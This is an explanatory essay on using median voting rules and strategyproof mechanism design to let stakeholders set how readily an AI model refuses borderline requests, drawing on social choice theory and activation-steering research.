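# Setting one contested model behaviour by a median rule, and what limited places do to truthful reporting

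## The problem and the ideas it rests on

A median rule lets a group settle a question whose answer is a number. Each member reports the number they would like best, and the middle report becomes the decision. Economists have studied such rules since the 1940s, usually for committees, tax rates or the siting of public buildings. They are interested in these rules because, under fairly specific conditions, nobody can do better by reporting anything other than their preferred number.

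An organisation that deploys an AI model can face the same sort of question when it decides how readily the model should refuse borderline requests, such as questions about drug doses or lock-picking, which most people ask for good reasons but a few do not. A model that refuses more of these requests will sometimes avoid helping a poisoner or a burglar, but it will also be less useful to nurses and locksmiths. People who have thought hard about this trade-off still disagree about how often a model should refuse. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat the alignment of any model that affects more than one person as a problem of social choice, the field that studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They add that participants who can influence the result may misreport what they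 want, at other people's expense.

Suppose the organisation puts the model's readiness to refuse on a scale from 0 to 100. At 0 the model answers every borderline request, and at 100 it refuses them all. Nine stakeholders want the model at 5, 10, 12, 15, 40, 70, 72, 75 and 80. A stakeholder's position is the point they like best, and the setting is the point at which the organisation fixes the model. The organisation sees only what the stakeholders report and cannot check whether the reports are true.

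### What goes wrong with the average

The obvious procedure is to take the mean, which is 42.1. This is 37.9 points from the position of the stakeholder at 80. If this stakeholder reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 44.3 and the gap shrinks to 35.7. The gain is small because each of the nine reports has only a ninth of the weight, but there is no penalty for exaggerating, and almost anyone whose position differs from the mean can do the same. Even a moderate stakeholder at 40 can get a setting of exactly 40 by reporting 21.

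If the four stakeholders at the top all report 100 while the other five tell the truth, the setting rises to 53.6, further from what the honest five want. The five then have every reason to report 0, which brings the setting to 44.4. At that point no one can get a setting they prefer by changing only their own report. The result is close to the honest mean of 42.1 only by coincidence. Had the top four all wanted 50, they would still have reported 100 and the setting would still be 44.4, but the honest mean would have been 31.3. From the reports, the organisation learns only which side of 44.4 each stakeholder is on.

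Real participants may have an incentive to exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators, the people who rate a model's answers for use in its training, as strategic agents once they understand how their ratings are combined. It relies on work by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), who showed that annotators can have an incentive to misreport when training in effect runs a Borda count, an election that awards points by rank. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) concludes that averaging is the wrong tool wherever the parties have a stake in the outcome and can misrepresent their preferences. Both arguments concern incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of people exaggerating. Still, stakeholders who represent an interest and know the rule have a better reason to exaggerate than most paid annotators do.

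### Why the median does not move

The median of the nine reports is the fifth, which is 40. It is still 40 if the stakeholder at 80 reports 100.

A stakeholder's preference is single-peaked if one setting is best and settings get steadily worse as they move away from it in either direction. For example, the stakeholder at 80 prefers 70 to 60, and 60 to 40. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) defines the condition by comparing only points on the same side of the peak, so it doesn't determine whether the stakeholder at 40 would prefer 15 or 70. A rule is strategyproof, or truthful, if no one can gain by reporting a false position, whatever the others report. The mean is not strategyproof, because the stakeholder at 80 can gain by reporting 100.

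If the other eight reports are fixed at 5, 10, 12, 15, 40, 70, 72 and 75, the stakeholder at 80 has a menu of possible medians from 15 to 40. A report in that range becomes the median, any lower report produces 15, and any higher one produces 40. The best option for someone who wants 80 is 40, which the honest report produces. The stakeholder at 5 has a menu from 40 to 70 and also does best with 40. The stakeholder at 40 has a menu from 15 to 70 and gets exactly 40.

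Wojtowicz and colleagues, following Barberà and Peleg (1990), prove a general result: a rule is strategyproof exactly when it in effect gives each participant their favourite item from a menu that depends only on the other people's reports. The mean also offers each participant such a menu, but an honest report doesn't always get them their favourite item. The menu for the stakeholder at 80 runs from 33.2 to 44.3. Reporting 80 yields 42.1, so they have to overstate their position to get 44.3, the item they like best.

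Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, note that under the median rule a group also cannot coordinate false reports so that every member gains. The four stakeholders at the top are already above the median, so reporting higher numbers doesn't change it. To raise it, they need somebody at 40 or below to report a higher number, and that person would lose by doing so. The guarantee assumes that nobody can pay anybody, so it no longer holds if the top four can compensate the stakeholder at 40.

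The median also has a democratic justification, which is older than the interest in truthfulness. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median position defeats every other proposal in a head-to-head majority vote. In a vote between 40 and 60, for example, the five stakeholders from 5 to 40 choose 40, and in a vote between 40 and 30, the five from 40 to 80 choose 40 again. With an even number of voters there can be two middle positions, and somebody has to break the tie. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, points out that Black thought it reasonable to assume that committee members vote according to their real valuations. Weymark nonetheless credits him with showing that the median is strategyproof too.

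The median is 40, but eight of the nine stakeholders prefer settings at least 25 points away from it. The median also depends on who is on the panel. If a second stakeholder at 70 replaced the one at 40, it would jump to 70. Stakeholders can't gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule, but an organisation can still control the result by choosing the panel.

### What else a rule should do

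Truthful reporting is easy to achieve if a rule has to meet no other standard. An organisation could fix the model at 90 and ignore all nine reports, or it could always adopt the position of one named stakeholder. Nobody gains by lying under either rule, but two further standards exclude both.

A rule is anonymous if it depends on the reports and not on who made them. If the stakeholders at 5 and 80 swapped reports, the median would still be 40, but a rule that always follows the first of them would move from 5 to 80. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change would help one person without harming another. A setting of 90 is not Pareto optimal, because all nine stakeholders would prefer 80. A setting of 40 is, because any move up hurts the people at 40 and below, and any move down hurts the people at 40 and above. With single-peaked preferences on a line, the Pareto optimal settings are exactly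 those from the lowest position to the highest, here 5 to 80.

That leaves a very wide range, and Pareto optimality does not rank the settings inside it. Computer scientists therefore measure the loss with the approximation ratio, which is the worst-case factor by which a rule falls short of the best outcome achievable by someone who knew every true position. The ratio depends on the aim. If the aim is to minimise the total distance between the positions and the setting, the median is the best choice and its ratio is 1. The total is 255 points at the median, 40, and 257.1 at the mean, because each step up from 40 towards the mean moves the setting further from five people and closer to only four.

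If the organisation cares instead about the worst-off stakeholder, the best setting is 42.5, halfway between the extremes, which leaves nobody more than 37.5 points away. The median leaves the stakeholder at 80 40 points away, about 1.07 times as far. This ratio can be higher in other groups. With five people at 0 and four at 100, the median is 0 and the worst-off are 100 points away, twice as far as they would be with a setting of 50. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 unless it uses chance. The halfway point is even easier to shift by misreporting than the mean is. By reporting 100, the stakeholder at 80 moves it from 42.5 to 52.5.

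### An impossibility theorem and the way around it

Most voting problems have no interesting truthful rule. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson suspected this in 1961, and Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved it for rules that don't involve chance. Mark Satterthwaite reached the result independently and published it in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules without chance that pick a single winner, accept every possible ranking of the alternatives and have at least three possible outcomes. Every such rule is either dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, or manipulable.

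A voting rule is manipulable if nothing guarantees that people cannot manipulate it. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, observes that this does not mean they can do so every time. Not knowing the other votes will often stop them. An organisation that publishes its rule and consults nine stakeholders who know one another is less protected by such ignorance than a national election is.

The median rule is consistent with the theorem because the theorem requires that voters be free to submit "every possible ranking" of the alternatives, and single-peakedness rules out most rankings. The rule can look like a counterexample because it has 101 possible outcomes, even in whole numbers, and no dictator. The stakeholder at 40 gets 40 in this group, for example, but would get only 70 if their preference changed to 90.

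The median rule can become manipulable if the restriction fails for even one person. Suppose the stakeholder at 80 cares mainly about predictability. This stakeholder most wants a model that refuses nearly everything borderline, would next accept one that refuses almost nothing, and least wants one in the middle, whose refusals users cannot foresee. An honest report of 80 produces a setting of 40, which is close to the worst case. A report of 15 produces a setting of 15, which this stakeholder prefers. The menu still runs from 15 to 40, but the stakeholder's favourite setting on it is now 15 instead of 40.

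Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, started from the restriction to single-peaked preferences and worked out which truthful rules it allows. Taking the average is not one of them, as *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (2021) notes. The restriction also assumes that the alternatives lie on a single line. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that Black's majority result does not carry over to alternatives that differ in more than one dimension.

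### From public buildings to model settings

Much of the mathematics for this task comes from research on facility location. In the basic problem, a town wants to build one library on a street. Each resident of the street wants the library close to home and may lie about where they live. The residents are the "agents" and the library is the "facility".

| Facility location | Refusal scale | In the example, under the median rule |
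|---|---|---|
| Agent | Stakeholder | One of the nine |
| Agent's location | Position | 80, for the highest |
| Facility's location | Setting | 40 |
| Distance to the facility | Dissatisfaction | 40 points, for the stakeholder at 80 |
| Social cost | Total dissatisfaction | 255 points |
| Maximum cost | Dissatisfaction of the worst-off | 40 points |

Researchers have always applied the facility location problem to more than buildings. Procaccia and Tennenholtz call the facility an abstraction of a public good and say it could also represent a national income tax rate. In their survey *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) mention the temperature of a classroom. A refusal setting is similar, since it is a single number that everyone has to live with.

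Even so, applying the theorems to a model's behaviour is an interpretation, and parts of it are shakier than others. The median rule's truthfulness requires only single-peaked preferences. The entries for total and greatest dissatisfaction depend on much stronger assumptions, because they treat dissatisfaction as distance. They assume that ten points too much refusal bothers a person as much as ten points too little, and that a point of distance weighs the same for every stakeholder. Metres along a street are the same for everyone, but the dissatisfaction of a hospital that finds the model ten points too strict may not be measurable in the same units as that of a school that finds it ten points too lax.

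Wojtowicz and colleagues set the problem up differently. They describe a model's behaviour by many features and assume that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of them. A person's ideal then generally lies at a corner of what is feasible, rather than at a moderate point on a line. The truthful rules they identify include voting separately on each kind of query and adopting the preferences of one randomly drawn participant. Their framework suits an organisation that wants to settle a model's whole character, while the line suits one that has a single disputed behaviour to set.

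A facility such as a library can fill up, but the basic model lets everyone use it, just as everyone in the example lives with the same setting. Other work in the field limits the number of places in each facility. Whether a model setting ever has such a limit depends on how the organisation deploys it.

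## Checking that the disagreement fits on one scale

A median of 40 is useful only if 40 corresponds to one specific model behaviour, and if each stakeholder likes a setting less the further it is from their own position. Either condition can fail, but an organisation can check both before it asks anyone for a position.

### Turning the behaviour up and down

Before the organisation asks people to choose a setting, it has to define what the setting measures. For refusals, it could list 200 borderline requests and define the setting as the percentage that the model refuses. But two models could both score 40 while refusing different requests, so the organisation also has to settle on one series of models, running from 0 to 100, for people to choose from.

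Activation steering is one way to produce such a series. It changes a model's internal state as the model writes, without changing its trained weights. Researchers show the model pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one with its opposite, and average the differences between the internal states that the two produce. They then multiply this average by a chosen strength and add it to the model's internal state. In principle, a larger strength produces more of the behaviour and a negative strength produces less.

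In practice, a behaviour can respond unevenly to steering. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four small models down and up and had another model grade their free-form answers from 0 to 4. The score for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, rose from 1.35 with downward steering to 2.29 with none and 2.77 with upward steering. The score for refusal rose from 2.25 to 2.62, then fell to 2.51. With only 24 prompts per behaviour, that drop may be noise, but there is no sign that upward steering increased refusal, as a scale would require. Raj had chosen the steering strengths using multiple-choice questions, and most of them also worked on new questions of that kind. An organisation should therefore test its scale on answers that the model writes itself.

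Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on one model and found that as steering gets stronger, a trait typically increases, peaks at a low or moderate steering strength and then fades. The steered answers scored 44.0 out of 100 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that were told to adopt the trait.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, had more success in raising refusals. They steered Gemma, a small Google model, along a direction derived from safety refusals. At strengths of 10, 30 and 60, it refused 95%, 97% and 100% of harmful prompts, and 25%, 59% and 99% of harmless ones. A stakeholder who asks for 80 in the hope of more safety should know that, over this range, stronger steering barely changes how many harmful prompts the model refuses and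 mostly makes it refuse more harmless ones.

Joad and colleagues found much the same trade-off along ten other refusal directions, though the wording of the refusals varied from moral judgement to terse confusion. If stakeholders care about the wording, the organisation has to hold it constant. It should also say which kind of refusal it means. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*) could control safety refusals with a single direction, but even five directions together did not reliably control refusals in general.

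A measured curve can correct a control whose equal steps don't produce equal changes in behaviour. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, recorded how strongly a model showed a trait at several steering strengths, fitted a curve that never falls, and used it to look up the strength for any score they wanted. For sycophancy in one model, target scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on new questions. Across seven traits and three models, the average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points. However, each model could reach only 14 to 22 of the 28 targets, and refusal was not one of the traits. An organisation that finds its model can't reach one end of the scale should shorten the scale before it collects positions. It also has to repeat the measurement whenever it retrains, because the strength needed for a given score can change. In the sycophancy case, a score of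 60 required a strength of 1.49 before further training of the steering component and 0.87 afterwards.

Written instructions are easier to use than steering, but they can be coarse. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to adjust a resource allocation, varying the instruction across ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". Over 6,620 runs, the ten words produced only five different typical outputs, and four of the weaker words had the same effect. Numbers seem to work better. In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025), the correlation between the trait level in the prompt and the model's questionnaire score was generally above 0.85. For openness in one model, it was only 0.486 with a brief description of the trait and 0.823 with a detailed one.

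Commercial controls are coarser still. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji use, each with the options More, Default and Less, but does not list refusal. OpenAI announced these controls on December 19, 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Each user sets them individually, so users don't have to agree on a setting.

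### Asking for a ranking

Single-peakedness concerns a person's whole ranking of the settings, so asking only for their favourite cannot test it. The organisation can show each stakeholder how the model answers the same requests at settings 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and ask them to rank the five sets of answers. It should hide the numbers, because people who see them may rank the settings by closeness to their favourite just to be consistent.

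*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives the test. A ranking is single-peaked exactly when it has no valley, which is a setting that the person ranks below one setting to its left and another to its right. One can check this by reading down the ranking and confirming that each setting after the first is next to one already named. The ranking 70, 50, 90, 30, 10 passes.

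Only 16 of the 120 possible rankings pass. The setting in last place must be one of the two ends, the next to last must be one of the two ends of what remains, and so on, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2. Nine people ranking at random would produce about one pass between them, so eight or nine passes would be strong evidence. The test would be much weaker with three settings. As *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) points out, a ranking of three fails only if the middle setting comes last, and two thirds of random rankings would pass.

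The stakeholder who wants predictability, and so prefers either extreme to the middle, ranks the settings 90, 70, 10, 30, 50. The first two choices look like those of any strict stakeholder, but the third is at the other end of the scale, and 50 ranks below both 30 and 70. If the organisation had asked only for a position, the stakeholder would have answered 80, and the organisation would not have noticed this pattern.

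A single ranking like this can also weaken the democratic case for the median. Suppose three stakeholders are choosing between settings of 10, 50 and 90. One ranks them 10, 50, 90, another ranks them 50, 90, 10, and the one who wants predictability ranks them 90, 10, 50. The median first choice is 50, but two of the three prefer 10 to 50. Two also prefer 50 to 90, and two prefer 90 to 10, so each setting would lose a majority vote against one of the others.

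A stakeholder's ranking can fail the check because the settings are in the wrong order. If we take Raj's refusal scores at face value, a stakeholder who wants as few refusals as possible would rank downward steering first (2.25), upward steering second (2.51) and no steering last (2.62). This ranking fails on a scale ordered by steering strength, because no steering is the middle option and comes last. It passes if the organisation reorders the models by how much they refuse. The organisation should therefore check the order of the settings before it concludes that a stakeholder has unusual preferences.

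There is little evidence on how often real people pass. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* reported in 2014 that its authors knew of no empirical studies. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) described the single-peaked elections in its dataset as degenerate, because their voters hardly disagreed about first place. Even elections that became single-peaked only after three candidates were removed had an average of about 1.5 different top choices. This is discouraging, since a median is useful only where people disagree about what is best. A panel that ranks refusal settings may do better, because those settings differ mainly in one way, while candidates differ in many.

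Discussion might help. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) mentions empirical studies in which deliberation sometimes made preferences single-peaked. An organisation could have stakeholders rank the five settings, discuss them and rank them again, then see whether more rankings pass the check.

Existing data on what people want from models cannot settle whether the disagreement fits on one scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from their choices between pairs of model responses, and found that they disagreed about which features were good, not only about how much each one mattered. But the model they used is a weighted sum of features, so if refusal were a single feature, everyone would want a refusal rate of either 0 or 100. Researchers can allow for moderate positions by adding features, such as the square of the refusal rate, but they would still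 have to test whether each person's preference curve has one peak.

### What a valley costs

The eight stakeholders with single-peaked rankings still have no reason to misreport, because the rule makes truthful reporting their best option whatever the others report. The ninth stakeholder's false report can still harm them, however. In the earlier example, it moved the setting from 40 to 15.

Under the plain median, any valley in a stakeholder's preferences can give them a reason to misreport. Suppose someone whose favourite position is 80 prefers 15 to 40. If four of the other eight stakeholders report 15 and four report 40, an honest report makes the median 40, but a report of 15 makes it 15, which this person prefers. The same construction works for any valley. Flat stretches do no harm, because someone indifferent between 15 and 40 gains nothing by changing the median from one to the other.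 Single-peaked preferences, with flat stretches allowed, are therefore the median's maximal domain, the largest set of preferences for which it is truthful whatever the others report.

Other generalized median rules, the family that Moulin identified, keep reporting truthful for more kinds of preferences because they give people less influence over the outcome. Under constant rules and dictatorships, nobody gains by misreporting, whatever shape their preferences have. A less drastic option is to limit the range of outcomes by adding phantoms, or fixed extra positions, to the reports. Suppose 50 is the worst setting for the stakeholder who wants predictability, and the organisation announces that the setting will be the median but never below 50. From 50 upwards this stakeholder's preferences have a single peak, so they no longer gain by misreporting.

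The drawbacks are considerable. In the example, the setting would rise from 40 to 50, the point this stakeholder likes least. If dissatisfaction is measured as distance from the setting, the group's total would rise from 255 to 265 points. The organisation would also have ruled out the positions of five of the nine stakeholders on its own authority.

If several rankings fail this check, the organisation can instead pick two settings and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody gains by voting for the setting they like less, whatever their preferences, but whoever picks the two settings has a lot of power.

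### When two traits are linked

Changing one behaviour usually changes others. In Raj's experiments, steering lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 10.24 percentage points on average, although only 14 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction showed a clear drop. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes miscalibration, which is too much or too little change in the requested trait, from side effects on other traits. It found side effects even in the strong models of the time. Further training reduced the overall error but did not remove the side effects.

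A median rule can still work when settings have side effects. If a given setting always has the same side effects, stakeholders who know about them can take them into account when they rank the settings, and each ranking may still have one peak. A hospital that asks for 80 might prefer 65 if it learned that the model makes more dosage errors at 80.

It is harder for the organisation to set two traits independently. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that suppressing one trait while keeping another gets harder as the model's internal directions for the two become more alike. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues got a steady response when they adjusted each of three personality traits alone, but the model's output became incoherent when they combined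 independently trained directions. They solved this by training each new direction on internal states that the earlier ones had already shifted, which let them make the model more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at once.

Even when two traits each fit on a scale, setting each by its own median does not guarantee truthful reports. Suppose the organisation also wants to set how fully the model explains its refusals. One stakeholder would ideally have refusals at 80 and explanations at 80, but if refusals are at 40, they want explanations at only 30, because rare refusals need less explanation. The median for refusals is 40. Given the other reports on explanations, this stakeholder can move that median anywhere from 20 to 60. Reporting their ideal of 80 produces 60, while reporting 30 produces 30, which they prefer. Separate medians give people no reason to misreport if each person's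 preferences on one trait stay the same whatever happens to the other. Settling refusals first and then asking about explanations removes this problem, but it can give people a reason to misreport on refusals to influence the later decision.

### Voting on requests instead of settings

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the single scale by looking at how a model's choices affect people. For each request, they take two possible responses, such as answering and refusing, and list how their features differ. They subtract one half from the model's probability of choosing the first response, multiply the feature differences by the result, and average over all the requests the model will receive. This average is the model's impact. A person's welfare is a weighted sum of the impact's features. The possible impacts form a convex set, so a single model can achieve any mixture of two achievable impacts,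 at least to a close approximation.

Suppose a model receives two kinds of question equally often. Answering one about drug doses adds 3 units of usefulness and 1 of risk, and answering one about lock-picking adds 1 unit of usefulness and 2 of risk. Three stakeholders value usefulness equally but weigh risk differently.

| Weight on a unit of risk | Drug doses | Lock-picking |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Answer | Answer |
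| 1 | Answer | Refuse |
| 4 | Refuse | Refuse |

Under voting by issues, the stakeholders vote on each request separately. With majority voting, the model answers the question about doses and refuses the one about lock-picking. It is half a unit more useful and a quarter of a unit less risky than a model that tosses a coin for each request. Nobody gains by voting dishonestly, because a vote on one request affects only that request and welfare adds up across requests.

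Under random dictatorship, the organisation draws one stakeholder by lot and follows their wishes. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can have the same expected impact. In the example, it would answer the question about doses two times in three and the one about lock-picking one time in three. Stakeholders again have no reason to misreport their wishes, but all three get only a third of the welfare that majority voting gives them.

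Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare, for example when a few people feel strongly and most people weakly disagree with them. The loss was limited in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and model responses, but some of the 2,387 annotators would still have been worse off than under a model that tossed a coin. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare would prevent that, but the version of the method that does so depends on how strongly people say they feel, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

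Their analysis also complicates the worry that annotators have reason to misreport. They show that ordinary training on pooled ratings has the same effect as following a randomly chosen annotator on each request. As random error in the ratings disappears, this becomes a truthful form of voting by issues. The result assumes that the model receives the same mix of requests in use as in training, and that people's preferences fit the weighted-sum model.

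Voting on requests suits stakeholders who disagree more about which requests to refuse than about how many. It does not help the stakeholder who wants predictability, because that preference concerns the pattern across requests, and the formal model adds up welfare one request at a time. Random dictatorship in a single AI model would be especially unwelcome to this stakeholder, since the AI model would answer the same lock-picking question on some days and refuse it on others.

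## Choosing a rule when one setting serves everyone

If the stakeholders' rankings pass the check for single peaks, the median is one of many rules that give no one a reason to misreport. The organisation therefore cannot use incentives to choose between these rules. They differ in how many stakeholders it takes to move the setting.

### Why the median is truthful

The menus in the nine-person example showed that three particular stakeholders had no reason to lie. To prove this in general, suppose the number of stakeholders is odd and all reports but one are fixed. Let M be the median when the last stakeholder reports honestly.

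If the stakeholder's true position is M, they already have their favourite setting. If it is above M, a false report at M or higher leaves the median at M, because it adds no reports below M and none above it. A false report below M either leaves the median at M or lowers it. Any change the stakeholder can cause therefore moves the setting further from their own position, which is worse for them than M because their preferences are single-peaked. The same argument applies in reverse to a position below M.

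The proof holds whatever the other reports are, so the stakeholder does not need to know or trust them. It also does not require comparing a setting above the stakeholder's position with one below it, so it holds even for someone who minds excess strictness far more than excess laxity.

With an even number of stakeholders, the organisation can announce in advance that it will always take the lower of the two middle reports, or always the higher. It should not average them, because a stakeholder could then gain by exaggerating. If one stakeholder wants 40 and another wants 80, the average is 60, but the second can raise it to 70 by reporting 100.

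Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call a rule "uncompromising" if it has the property this proof relies on. When a stakeholder's position is above the outcome, any other report at or above the outcome leaves the outcome unchanged, and the same holds below. They prove that every uncompromising rule is strategyproof. They also prove that every strategyproof rule that respects unanimity (if everyone wants 40, the setting is 40) is uncompromising. Under an uncompromising rule, a stakeholder at 80 gains nothing by exaggerating and no influence by offering to settle for 60.

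Some organisations will dislike this and would prefer a rule under which every report shifts the setting a little, as it does with the mean. Border and Jordan show that no such rule can be uncompromising. An uncompromising rule that responds smoothly to all the reports, with no kinks, is either constant or a dictatorship.

They also show that linked traits cause trouble for rules other than the median. If each person's preferences on one trait do not depend on the other, every truthful rule that respects unanimity sets the two traits separately, using an uncompromising rule for each. If preferences can link the traits even slightly, the only such rules are dictatorships.

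### Moulin's theorems

When stakeholders may have any single-peaked preferences, Moulin's 1980 theorems identify all the truthful rules that are peak-only, meaning that they use only the reported positions. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) restate the results in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, with n as the number of stakeholders.

| Required properties | Form of the rule | Numbers to choose for nine stakeholders |
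|---|---|---|
| Strategyproof | Min-max formula | 512 |
| Strategyproof and anonymous | Median of n reports and n + 1 phantoms | 10 |
| Strategyproof, anonymous and Pareto optimal | Median of n reports and n − 1 phantoms | 8 |

Each row works in both directions. Every rule of the given form has the properties, and no other peak-only rule does.

With nine stakeholders and ten phantoms, the setting is the tenth-smallest of the nineteen numbers. If all ten phantoms are at 90, the setting is 90 whatever the stakeholders report. If five are at 50 and five at 100, the setting is the stakeholders' median, or 50 if that median is lower.

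A floor of 50 is not Pareto optimal, because nine people who all wanted 5 would still get 50. When all nine report 0, Pareto optimality requires a setting of 0. The median is the tenth number, which in this case is the lowest phantom, so that phantom must be at 0. By the same reasoning, the highest phantom must be at 100. These two cancel out in the median, which leaves eight phantoms for the organisation to place.

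In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) explain why no cleverer anonymous rule exists. They start with the cases in which everyone reports either 0 or 100. Under an anonymous rule, the outcome then depends only on how many people report 100. With nine stakeholders, that number runs from zero to nine, so there are ten outcomes to record.

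In any other set of reports, everyone above the outcome can move their report to 100, and everyone below it can move theirs to 0, without changing the outcome, because truthful peak-only rules are uncompromising. If nobody reported the outcome itself, all the reports are now at 0 or 100, so the outcome must be one of the ten already recorded. The outcome is therefore always either somebody's report or one of ten fixed points, which are the phantoms.

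Without anonymity, the organisation has to choose a number for every possible group of stakeholders, including the empty group. Write b(S) for the number attached to group S. Adding members to a group may lower its number but never raise it. The min-max formula is:

setting = the minimum, over all groups S, of max(highest report in S, b(S))

The members of S can guarantee a setting no higher than b(S) by all reporting b(S) or less. Suppose the organisation wants any majority to be able to lower the setting to 50, but no further unless its safety team, the stakeholder at 70, agrees. It chooses b(S) = 0 for groups of five or more that include the safety team, 50 for other groups of five or more, and 100 for smaller groups. The five stakeholders from 5 to 40 then get a setting of 50 instead of 40. If the safety team wanted 30, the setting would be 30. Nobody has a reason to misreport, even though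 one stakeholder has more power than the rest.

Border and Jordan found a real rule of this unequal kind in the Iranian Consortium, a group of oil companies. From 1954 its members voted on Iran's total annual output, with each company's vote weighted by its fixed share. The consortium chose the highest output that companies with at least 70% of the shares had voted to reach or exceed.

The peak-only assumption excludes some truthful rules. A majority vote between settings of 10 and 90 is truthful but not peak-only, because a stakeholder's position of 40 doesn't reveal which of the two they prefer. Border and Jordan were able to replace the assumption with a requirement that the rule respect unanimity, which a vote between two settings does not. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013), in *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money*, also dropped the assumption, in a model with a finite number of options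 and a particular form of preferences. They found that every truthful, anonymous and Pareto optimal rule that doesn't use chance is a median with n − 1 phantoms. An organisation that insists on these properties therefore gains nothing by asking stakeholders how strongly they feel, because the rule could not use the answers.

### Where to put the phantoms

With nine reports and eight phantoms, the setting is the ninth smallest of the seventeen numbers. It is at or below 30, for example, exactly when at least nine of the numbers are. If two phantoms are at or below 30, at least seven of the stakeholders' reports must be too. By placing the phantoms, the organisation decides how many stakeholders it takes to bring the setting down to each point on the scale.

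| Position of the eight phantoms | Stakeholders needed to bring the setting down to a point | Setting | Total distance | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0, four at 100 | 5 for any point below 100 | 40 | 255 | 40 |
| 11.1, 22.2, and so on to 88.9 | 9 for points below 11.1, falling in steps to 1 from 88.9 | 44.4 | 259.4 | 39.4 |
| Two at 0, six at 100 | 7 for any point below 100 | 72 | 291 | 67 |
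| All eight at 50 | 9 for points below 50, 1 from 50 upwards | 50 | 265 | 45 |

Four phantoms at each end cancel out and leave the ordinary median. The case for the median is majority support, since 40 would defeat 44.4, 50 or 72 by five votes to four. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, strengthen this case without assuming that anybody might lie. They require that the chosen setting could never lose a majority vote to one the rule did not choose, under any rankings consistent with people's positions, because an organisation that collects only positions does not know how people rank the other settings. They also require that the rule be Pareto optimal and that changes in the most extreme positions not affect the result. For an odd number of voters and a finite list of options, only the median meets all three requirements.

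Evenly spaced phantoms make the rule proportional, but the setting may lack majority support. A rule is proportional if the setting is the average whenever everyone is at one end of the scale or the other. With five people at 0 and four at 100, a proportional rule gives 44.4, while the median is 0. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* proves that evenly spaced phantoms are the only way to combine proportionality with truthfulness and respect for unanimity. If k of the nine people are at 100 and the others are at 0, the median of the seventeen numbers is the k-th phantom. Proportionality requires a setting of 100k/9, so the k-th phantom must be there. The harder part of the proof shows that a rule with these properties must be anonymous.

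The same work explains why the mean ended up at 44.4 once all nine stakeholders exaggerated. Evenly spaced phantoms produce the same setting from honest reports. This match holds for any set of positions, provided strategic stakeholders under the mean reach a point where nobody can gain by changing only their own report. An organisation drawn to the mean may as well use these phantoms, since it gets the same setting and also learns what people want.

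With two phantoms at 0 and six at 100, the rule is biased towards caution, because it takes seven of the nine stakeholders to bring the setting down. Prior knowledge of the population could justify this bias. Suppose earlier research shows that people who want a stricter model lose, on average, three times as much from not getting it as people who want a laxer one. If six stakeholders prefer a lax setting to a strict one, choosing it would gain them 6 units in total, while the other three would lose 9. If seven prefer it, they would gain 7 and the other two would lose 6. The organisation should therefore require seven supporters for the laxer setting, and should do so at every point on the scale if the same ratio holds throughout.

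Gershkov and colleagues work out the best placement more generally, for an organisation that wants to maximise total welfare and knows how preferences are distributed. In their simplest case, the number of phantoms at each level is proportional to the share of the population that likes that level best. Information about how strongly people feel can thus influence the rule, but only as an average the organisation knows beforehand. Jennings and colleagues similarly show that evenly spaced phantoms are the best truthful choice if every position on the scale is equally likely and people's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their preferred position.

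An appeal to prior knowledge is also the easiest of these justifications to abuse. An organisation that simply prefers a cautious model could put six phantoms at 100 and cite a survey. Stakeholders would still gain nothing by lying, so a test for profitable lies would not expose the problem. The organisation should publish the evidence along with the phantoms and let stakeholders challenge both.

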